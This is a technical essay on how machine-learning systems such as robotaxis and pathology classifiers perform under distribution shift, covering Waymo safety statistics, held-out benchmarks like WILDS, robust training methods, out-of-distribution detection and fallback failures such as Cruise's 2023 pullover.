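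The comparison with human drivers adds more uncertainty. Waymo adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive within each city, but lacked the data to adjust for the time of day. It also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. The analysis combines data from many software versions, so it describes the service over several years better than the latest release.

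*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Waymo has mileage data that public crash databases lack. Waymo's involvement makes a comparison with human drivers possible, but the company has an interest in the result, so the paper calls for open methods and independent replication. Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has made a separate comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that this comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers across four markets, but higher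 in Austin. Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a narrower class of crash.

This is strong evidence that a long tail of surprises has not made Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers on the streets they serve. It doesn't show that the surprises have stopped, because a car can meet something new and still avoid an injury by braking or asking a remote employee for help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points to recent recalls and argues that robotaxis still depend on remote employees. He thinks developers may need at least a decade to cover enough unusual situations with training alone, if they can do it at all. Waymo replies that its cars regularly meet many of the difficult situations a person meets in a lifetime of driving, and that their crash rate would be much higher if the cars couldn't handle those situations.

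### What an average says about rare situations

Waymo's reply works for situations common enough to affect the average. Suppose its cars had an undiscovered fault that killed someone once every 50 million miles. That fault alone would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly double the American average of 1.09. But it would add only 0.02 to a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the headline reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%.

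Such a fault would be easier to detect in the count of serious crashes. It would be expected to cause about five serious crashes in 271 million miles, and Waymo had about three of all kinds. Even with the fault, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing three or fewer, so the record makes the fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of deaths and doesn't report them separately.

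The average is also a poor guide to how a car will behave in a particular situation. If the fleet had met 30 funeral processions and handled them all safely, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate as high as 10% per procession, however many ordinary miles the cars had driven. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in average harm only a starting point for judging safety. The reduction is still important, because the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have hurt people in ordinary traffic.

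The average gives no bound for conditions outside the record. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities had no appreciable snowfall. A developer that wants to operate in a snowy city has almost no relevant trials for the rule of three and has to collect evidence in snow.

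## Training and testing for conditions outside the data

A developer can measure how well a car drives in a new city by leaving one city out of the training data and testing the car there. This test doesn't measure how the car drives in snow if the developer has no recordings from snowy cities. The same approach works for hospitals, cameras, users and periods of time.

### Holding out whole groups

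Builders ordinarily test a system on examples set aside at random. These come from the same places and weeks as the training examples, so the score measures performance only in familiar conditions. To test for shift, builders set aside every example from one hospital or city. If the system will be used next year, they set aside the most recent months of data.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with tests of this kind. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model classifies small patches of microscope images of lymph nodes by whether they contain tumour tissue. The training data come from three hospitals, the data for choosing settings from a fourth, and the final test data from a fifth. An ordinary image classifier was right on 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals but only 70.3% of patches from the fifth, where the staining and imaging differed.

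A random split would have hidden this drop, because nearly every test patch would have had close neighbours in the training data. According to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the 455,954 patches come from only 50 slides, or about 9,100 per slide.

The large number of patches can also make the result look more certain than it is. With 85,054 test patches, the chance error in the accuracy at that hospital is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but the test covers just one hospital. When *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* repeated the experiment, the model scored 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. A buyer at a sixth hospital therefore has only two relevant results to go on.

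A lower score in a new place may also mean that the task is harder there. Wheat, for example, grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual heads harder to detect. Koh and colleagues checked this by training a second model partly on images from the new regions and testing both models there. The second scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so unfamiliarity lowered the first model's score by about 14 percentage points. In data on police stops in New York, by contrast, models did worse for some racial groups even when the researchers trained them specifically on those groups, so distribution shift could not explain the difference.

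The WILDS benchmark can't show how often distribution shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out a set of driving images from different locations because the change of location made no appreciable difference.

### Reporting the worst group

An average over groups can hide a serious failure. In another WILDS test, a program that detects toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% for the worst group of comments, where the groups depended on which demographic identities the comments mentioned. Shifts in time and region can also combine. A model that classified land use in satellite images did about equally well across regions until Koh and colleagues tested it on images from later years, where it did better in some regions than in others.

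The worst group's score is unreliable if the groups are small. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time for every user, and its builders test it on ten reviews from each of 100 users. The program has about a 72% chance of scoring 60% or less for at least one user through bad luck alone. For product reviews, WILDS therefore reports the accuracy at the 10th percentile of users instead of the minimum. Builders with only a few groups can report every score and the number of examples behind it.

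### What has changed since WILDS

The WILDS project later added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets and kept the original tests, so old and new results remain comparable. But large models trained on broad collections of medical images have made Camelyon17 much easier. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted a simple classifier on top of each of eight foundation models, using patches from one hospital, and tested it at each of the other four. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random healthy one. The averages ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was trained on pathology slides. These figures are not directly comparable with the accuracies in WILDS, but they leave little room for improvement.

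A much smaller change can also close most of the gap. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network from scratch. Its AUROC was 0.998 at the training hospitals and 0.754 at a new one. When they altered every image to look as if the same laboratory had stained it, the AUROC at the new hospital rose to 0.984. This worked because they knew that the stain was the main difference between the hospitals, but builders often don't know what the main difference is.

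Newer tests cover more hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB examined 20 foundation models across 34 medical centres and found them still sensitive to non-biological differences. The paper also describes a study that scanned the same slides on different machines. The models' AUROC stayed largely stable, but their confidence scores shifted, and larger models were not reliably better. A hospital that refers every patient above a fixed score could therefore refer different patients after replacing its scanner.

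In *OODBench* (2026), a broader test, general models that handle both images and text also scored significantly lower on unusual images than on ordinary ones.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Testing in new conditions is expensive, so it would help if the ordinary score predicted the result. It often does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in familiar conditions against its accuracy in new ones. After they rescaled the axes with the bell curve, the points for many shifts fell almost on a straight line:

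| Shift | Share of variation the line explains (R²) |
|---|---|
| A second collection of ImageNet photographs | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years and the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data usually moved it along the line. A more accurate model on the line still loses accuracy in new conditions. Suppose a model scores 90% in familiar conditions and 80% in new ones. If the line has a slope of one on the rescaled axes, a model that scores 95% in familiar conditions will score about 89% in new ones.

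Camelyon17 is an exception to this pattern. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse when training data contains wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. This may do little harm until those features change.

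Builders therefore need to test several models in the new conditions before they rely on such a line. If they have no data from those conditions, they can at least try holding out the edge of the data they have, such as the darkest or foggiest recordings. Aguilar and colleagues compared four ways of representing inputs for a model that had to continue a wave beyond its training range. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on random parts of the training data, identified the right representation in 81.3% of 300 trials. Testing on a strip just beyond the training range identified it in every trial. This was an easy case, because the right representation was among the four candidates.

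### Broader data and augmentation

Training on data that includes more of the new conditions is the best-supported way to improve results in them. In Koyun's comparison, the leading models had been trained on pathology slides and the general model did worst, which shows that the kind of data matters. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ordinary photographs raised some models for wildlife cameras above the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data, but it did not make results on Camelyon17 more predictable.

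More data from the same place is less useful, and can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy elsewhere. Koyun varied the number of labelled examples from the first hospital or dataset and measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy in the second. Where models transferred poorly, with an AUROC below about 0.85, extra labels made the match worse in 86–88% of cases. Where the AUROC was above 0.95, they did so in only 1%. If the match gets worse as builders add data from the old place, they should treat that as a warning sign and collect examples from the new place instead.

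Augmentation means training on altered copies of existing examples, such as darker, blurred or recoloured images. It takes little extra work and trains the model to ignore those differences. On Camelyon17, strong augmentation greatly reduced the variation between models at the new hospital but didn't eliminate it. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved results on images with real blur, and a method that helped on a standard image collection but consistently worsened results on satellite images. An alteration must also leave the right answer unchanged. Mirroring images is harmless when training a model to detect pedestrians, but it would teach a sign-reading model to confuse "turn left" with "turn right".

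### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is worst:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, g is a group, P_g is the distribution of inputs and answers in that group, and ℓ is the penalty for an error. In practice, the training program repeatedly gives more weight to the group with the highest current error.

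Suppose the builders of the pedestrian detector can choose between two models:

| | Day error | Night error | Average with 5% night images | Average with 50% night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 1.95% | 10.5% |
| Model B | 3% | 8% | 3.25% | 5.5% |

Ordinary training selects A because its average error on the training mix is lower. Group DRO selects B because B's error on its worst group is 8%, compared with 20% for A. Unlike importance weighting, group DRO does not require the builders to know the future mix. B's average error can't exceed 8% whatever the proportions of day and night.

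This guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the data, so it does not cover snow if snow is not one of the groups. It also assumes that the error rates measured for each group are accurate. The method has a drawback too, since B makes three times as many errors by day. If one group is difficult because its images are too blurred for anyone to read, the method may reduce accuracy on other groups while barely improving that one. In WILDS, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but it did not help at new hospitals.

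### Invariant learning

Invariant learning searches for features that predict the answer equally well everywhere. Suppose a shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis for 80% of X-rays at each of two hospitals, while an ink mark gives it for 95% at the first and 75% at the second. If the hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, the mark is right for 85% overall, so ordinary training favors it. An invariant method favors the shadow, which is more likely to work at a third hospital that makes no such marks.

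Two well-known methods apply this idea. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features when the best way to predict the answer from them differs between groups. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the averages and correlations of a network's internal features, so that the part of the network that gives the answer receives similar features for images from every group.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift, which helps explain when these methods should work. In a correlation shift, a misleading link, such as the one with the ink mark, weakens or reverses. In a diversity shift, the inputs are of a kind the training data did not cover, such as snow. Invariant learning targets correlation shift, but it can detect a misleading feature only if the feature's usefulness varies between the training groups. If both hospitals made their marks equally reliably, the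 mark would look as invariant as the shadow.

These methods perform less well in tests than the argument for them implies. The table compares them with ordinary training on three WILDS tests and on PACS, where a model learns from three styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and must recognise objects in a fourth. The PACS scores come from *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). The wildlife score is F1, which combines missed and false detections, and the others are accuracies.

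| Test | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 86.2 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

CORAL and IRM did well on the comments only because Koh and colleagues' versions also trained the model on more examples from the small groups.

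### DomainBed and later comparisons

The PACS scores for these methods come from DomainBed, a set of tests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020. They suspected that researchers had tuned their own methods more carefully than the ordinary training used for comparison, so they gave every method the same data and tuning effort. Well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat many specialised methods, according to the summary in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

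Later papers report gains, but these are hard to interpret. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best method on PACS scored 87.3%, against 83.8% for ordinary training. Ordinary training scored 85.5% in the earlier table, so about half of the apparent gain could come from a weaker baseline.

Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That conclusion fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but understates those on detecting motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. However, a method that was among the best at recognising actions in kitchen videos came last on motor faults. Specialised methods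 are therefore worth trying, but a builder has little reason to expect the best method on a published test to be the best on a new task.

Researchers also disagree about how to choose a model's settings. On DomainBed, models did better in new conditions when their settings were chosen using data from familiar conditions rather than from a separate unfamiliar group. On WILDS, using an unfamiliar group worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of groups may explain the difference. WILDS has many similar groups, such as hundreds of cameras, so a model's performance on one unfamiliar camera is a better guide to its performance on another than performance on cartoons is to performance on photographs in DomainBed.

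### Searching for dangerous scenarios in a simulator

Held-out data contains only recorded events, so developers use simulators to test dangerous or very rare events. A search program can look for simulator settings that make the system fail.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, a test program that picks the distance between them and the car at random from 10 to 100 metres will produce a collision in under 4% of runs. A search program instead records how much room was left after each run and tries settings close to those that left the least. It moves from 40 metres to 20 and then to 14, and soon finds the distance at which the car can no longer avoid the pedestrian. The search has a greater advantage when the tests also vary the car's speed, the light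 and the road surface, because collisions may then occur in only a tiny fraction of the possible settings.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of stress test as a game in which the designer tries to minimise losses and an opponent tries to maximise them. The opponent may only choose conditions within a set distance of normal ones. Setting that distance requires judgement, because too large a distance allows cases that no design can handle, such as a pedestrian appearing one metre in front of the car, while too small a distance excludes storms.

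A search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. If the car hits the pedestrian in 4% of close encounters, and close encounters occur on one trip in 10,000, the expected rate is four collisions per million trips. The simulator can supply the 4%, but the frequency of close encounters has to be measured on real roads.

### Driving world models and long-tail datasets

A driving world model is a learned simulator that generates the sensor data a car would receive, given a description of the scene and the car's actions. In a conventional simulator, engineers build the scene object by object. The British company Wayve introduced a world model called GAIA-2 in 2025, and Waymo announced its own in February 2026. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant on the road.

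Developers have also published collections of real rare events. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset (2025) contains 4,021 recordings (about 12 hours) of situations that each occur in less than 0.03% of driving. Human raters scored several possible paths for the car, because the recorded driver's path may not be the only good one in an unusual situation.

World models can generate things that no engineer programmed, such as an elephant, which weakens the old objection that simulators contain only what their builders put in. But a person or an automatic process still has to request the elephant, and it has to move and reflect laser light as a real one would. Dai and colleagues add that the usual training of generative models rewards typical results and smooths away rare ones. A world model may therefore be least accurate in the rare situations that developers most need it to simulate.

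A simulator can leave out what later causes a failure. At Thule, a simulator built from the designers' list would have included missiles, meteors and satellites, but not the moon. Even with the moon added, it would have produced the alarm only if it also reproduced late echoes. The Ariane 5 simulations left out the faulty unit.

Systems can also fail in situations their designers anticipated. Dai and colleagues cite a Waymo recall, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let cars pass stopped school buses. Any American designer would think to include school buses, so the problem was more likely in how the software or its tests handled them.

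### Linking simulated results to real ones

The most direct evidence on how well simulation predicts real driving comes from running the same scenario in a simulator and on a test track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Most of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all of those that were safe in simulation were safe on the track. This supports using simulation to choose track tests. The experiment was small, with one car and one kind of encounter, so it doesn't show that the same simulator would accurately predict how the car behaves in snow.

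Developers can also compare several versions of their software in simulation and on real roads. If the versions that do better in simulation also do better on the road, the simulator is useful for choosing between versions, even if its collision rates are wrong. Camelyon17 shows why developers have to check this separately for each kind of condition.

Measuring how different two sets of images look cannot safely replace such tests. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained models to find dividing cells in tumour images. Their F1 score averaged 0.683 on images from the scanner they had trained on and 0.325 on images from a different scanner. A standard measure of divergence, related to the one in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, did not reflect this drop.

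### When developers tune to the test

Once developers use a test's results to make choices, the test no longer reliably shows how a system will perform in new conditions. In WILDS, accuracy at the fifth hospital averaged about 70% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If a team trains 20 copies by the same method and the scores follow a bell curve, the best copy can be expected to score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or about 82%. A team that keeps that copy and reports its score may have a model that really is better at the fifth hospital, but it has no evidence that the model will be better at other hospitals.

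The same thing happens more slowly when many teams publish results on one test. Lin and colleagues note that conclusions from a benchmark can change on a newly collected test set, and that repeated use and leaked test data weaken those conclusions further. Miller and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because models kept almost the same ranking on new versions of familiar image collections. But the models' accuracy fell substantially, so some that met a pass mark on the old test would have failed it on the new one.

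*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that standard tests of how models handle conditions outside their training data are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the training data included the test images.

Simulated scenarios also become less useful as tests when developers reuse them. If developers repair the software after each failure and then rerun the same 1,000 scenarios, a perfect score shows only that the repairs worked on those scenarios. To estimate how the car will handle others, they need scenarios they did not use to make the repairs. Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers verify a model with data that its developers did not have during training. The testers can withhold a set of scenarios, or the data from one hospital or city, until the developers have finished, use it once, and replace it before testing the next version.

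## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing a response

Tests on held-out situations can cover only those that someone has recorded or simulated, and a system in use will encounter others. Out-of-distribution detection means judging, while the system runs, whether an input is unlike those it was built on. If it is, the system may need to use a fallback. Builders have to design the detector and the fallback together, because the best setting for the detector depends on what the fallback does.

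### Four ways to score an input

A detector turns each input into a number and raises an alarm if the number crosses a threshold. Many detectors get this number from the classifier they protect. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, f_k(x), for each possible answer *k*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k|x) = e^(f_k(x)) / Σ_j e^(f_j(x))

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the largest of these probabilities, max_k p(k|x), is low. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that this can work even when the network is confident about unfamiliar inputs. Their network for reading handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But real digits usually got even higher confidence, so a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image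 90% of the time (an AUROC of 90%). The method did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs were similar to the familiar ones. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% for words from blogs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 3 and −2. The energy score also takes their overall size into account:

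E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

The energies here are about −10 and −3. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so the second input is more likely to be unfamiliar. The score can still fail badly on the program that separates cats from dogs by weight. Suppose its logits for an animal of *w* kilograms are (w − 10)/4 for "dog" and −(w − 10)/4 for "cat". A 4 kg cat has an energy of about −1.5 and a 500 kg horse has an energy of about −122.5, so the horse looks far more familiar.

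Another approach measures how far an input is from the training data. Just before it computes the logits, a network represents each input as a list of numbers, its features e(x). The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the average features μ_c of each class *c*, allowing for their usual spread Σ:

d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

With a single feature, this distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If dogs average 20 kg with a standard deviation of 5 kg, the horse is 96 standard deviations away and sets off the alarm. But a 20 kg sheep has a distance of zero, because weight is the only feature.

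Image classifiers have the same weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. In larger networks, using only the most informative features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best features for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so builders can't choose the best features without knowing which unfamiliar images the system will encounter.

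A fourth method trains several models and measures how much they disagree. One common formula is

I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m), where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Here M is the number of models, p_m is the set of probabilities from model *m*, p̄ is their average, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If two models both give a blurred animal a 50% chance of being a dog, the disagreement is zero, even though each prediction is uncertain. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the disagreement is 0.92 bits. This method misses errors that the models share. For example, several copies of the skin-lesion program could all rely on ink marks and give the same wrong answer.

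Li and colleagues argue that such methods don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. A classifier's uncertainty shows how hard it is to choose among the known answers, and distance shows whether the features are unusual. They find that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch. This is a good reason to distrust a detector's score on one collection of images as a guide to its score on another. Detectors are still useful, because even one that measures something slightly different can catch many unfamiliar inputs.

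### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but also raises an alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 familiar inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. At ten images a second, a car would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

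The same detector would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where 95% of its alarms would be real. The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. But unfamiliar images made up about two-thirds of one of their tests, so the result from that test would not apply to ordinary driving.

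For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. If errors on successive images were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would cut the rate to 0.0125% while still catching 86% of unfamiliar inputs, and about 41% of alarms would be real. But these errors are rarely independent. A reflection that causes a false alarm in one image will probably be in the next two as well. Waiting also takes time that the car may need for braking.

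An alarm is still informative when it is probably false. It raises the chance that an input is unfamiliar from 0.01% to 0.19%, a nineteenfold increase. That may justify slowing slightly, but not stopping in traffic.

### When detection cannot be learned

Some of these limits would remain with unlimited training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call detection learnable if a single learning method gets as close as desired to the best available detector when it has enough familiar examples. It must do this for every mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration:

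E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

S is a sample of *n* examples, all familiar, A(S) is the detector the method produces from them, and R_D is a detector's average penalty for errors on the mix D. The infimum, inf, is the lowest average penalty that any permitted detector *h* can approach.

They prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a program learns the weights of dogs, most of which weigh between 15 and 25 kg. One animal shelter has only dogs and horses. Another has only dogs and sheep, and the sheep weigh the same as the dogs and greatly outnumber them. The best detector for the first shelter accepts a 20 kg animal, and the best one for the second rejects it. The training data is the same for both, so no method can produce the right detector for each shelter.

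Detection can also be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, in this case, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite number suffices because, with enough data, a detector could memorise every familiar input and reject everything else. This is little help in practice, because a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10^24,082 possible versions.

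Their results are more encouraging for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that different uses need different detectors rather than one universal detector. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, and turns several of the negative results into positive ones. But it finds cases without any overlap where detection is still not learnable. Builders therefore have to state which unfamiliar inputs a detector is meant to catch, and test it on those.

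### Changes that leave the data looking normal

A system can also face a new situation in which every reading looks ordinary. Suppose the hospital robot's brakes wear until they slow it half as quickly as before. Its speeds, brake commands and distances may all stay within their usual ranges, while only the relationship between a brake command and the resulting loss of speed changes.

*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies changes in a system's dynamics that cause no distribution shift in its data. The paper uses "distribution shift" more narrowly than a definition that covers the joint pattern of all readings, which would count the worn brakes as a shift. Under either definition, a detector that looks for unusual values will miss such a change.

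The paper introduces eight sets of test data containing such changes and finds that existing detectors do much worse on them once two flaws in the usual scoring are removed. One flaw is choosing the alarm threshold using the test answers. The other is point adjustment, which uses the true answers to count missed readings as detected, usually by treating a single alarm during a fault as detection of the whole fault. If a fault lasts for 100 readings, a program that raises alarms at random on 5% of readings has a 99.4% chance of full credit. This helps explain why, with both flaws present, even untrained methods could match or beat established detectors.

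The paper's own method builds a model of the system's behaviour and checks whether new data fits it. It outperformed the alternatives on all eight sets and on six collections of real data. The hospital robot's measurement of how quickly it slows down, required in the hazard analysis, is a simple check of the same kind. Such checks need a measurable relationship that is expected to stay constant, which is easier to find for brakes than for pedestrians' behaviour.

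### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input can be unfamiliar without causing a mistake, and most mistakes may happen on familiar inputs:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A pedestrian by day | A pedestrian by day, half hidden by a van |
| Unfamiliar input | A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, detected as a person | The same costume, detected as a statue |

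Sinha and colleagues distinguish a change in the data from the limits of a model's competence. Competence depends partly on how the system uses the model's output. A delivery drone that mistakes a bush for a small tree may still land safely.

Suppose a model receives a million inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar. It gets 40 of the unfamiliar inputs wrong, along with 1% of the familiar ones, or 9,999. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch only 40 of the 10,039 errors, or 0.4%, and its other 60 alarms would be for inputs the model handled correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. Builders should measure how well a system does each, because unfamiliar inputs may cause the worst accidents even if they cause few of the errors.

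### No response is safe everywhere

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how a system should respond to each alert, including its immediate action and how staff will correct the cause. There are five common immediate actions:

| Response | Where it can work | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain from answering | A program leaves an X-ray to a radiologist | A pedestrian detector gives no answer while the car keeps moving |
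| Slow down | A street in light fog | A motorway, where traffic behind is fast |
| Stop | A wide hospital corridor | A railway crossing |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | The learned planner fails but the sensors work | The sensors supply wrong distances to both controllers |
| Ask a person | A parked car is waiting to leave | A child runs into the road |

A controller is verified when engineers have proved that it will keep a system within safe limits under stated conditions. One condition is that it takes over early enough. The hospital robot needs 1.05 metres to stop on a dry floor. If the detector takes 0.3 seconds to raise an alarm, the robot travels another 0.45 metres at 1.5 metres per second, so it must be at least 1.5 metres from a person when the detector starts to respond. The proof also no longer applies if a glass door causes the distance sensor to give a wrong reading.

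Engineers who work on automated driving often call the goal of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and other choices may be less risky.

### Cruise's pullover in October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 km/h, and its front wheel ran over her. Koopman used reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull out of traffic. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

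The car's fallback, pulling over, was suitable for a different kind of crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its cars were programmed to either pull over or stay still depending on features of the collision, such as the point of impact. The software classified this crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over. The choice of fallback therefore depended on the software's interpretation of the scene, which was already wrong. The car had braked for an object that the software treated as a possible person, and a side camera captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not identify that she was under the car.

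Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for their advice, and that no car should move after such a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is. A rough calculation supports him. If blocking a lane for a minute counts as 1 unit of harm and dragging a trapped person counts as 100,000, a one-minute wait is better whenever the chance of a trapped person exceeds 1 in 100,000. Waiting could be much more harmful on a dark motorway, where another vehicle might hit the stopped car. Koopman suggests that the quick pullover may have been a response to heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets.

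A simpler check ended the dragging. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car and one wheel spun, so the car's motion no longer matched its software's prediction. This mismatch triggered a gradual stop, although the software still had not recognised her. Without the check, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testers would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was lower. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The update corrects the response to this crash, but a reviewer would also want to know how the new software behaves when it misjudges a different crash.

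### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait at the intersection for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed replies.

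Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with California's utilities regulator. It detected the first dark signals around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer at a dark signal.

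The city's emergency managers also had trouble reaching the company. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the department said responders had to move many of the stalled cars, but Waymo knew of only two. Either its records were incomplete or her description was too broad.

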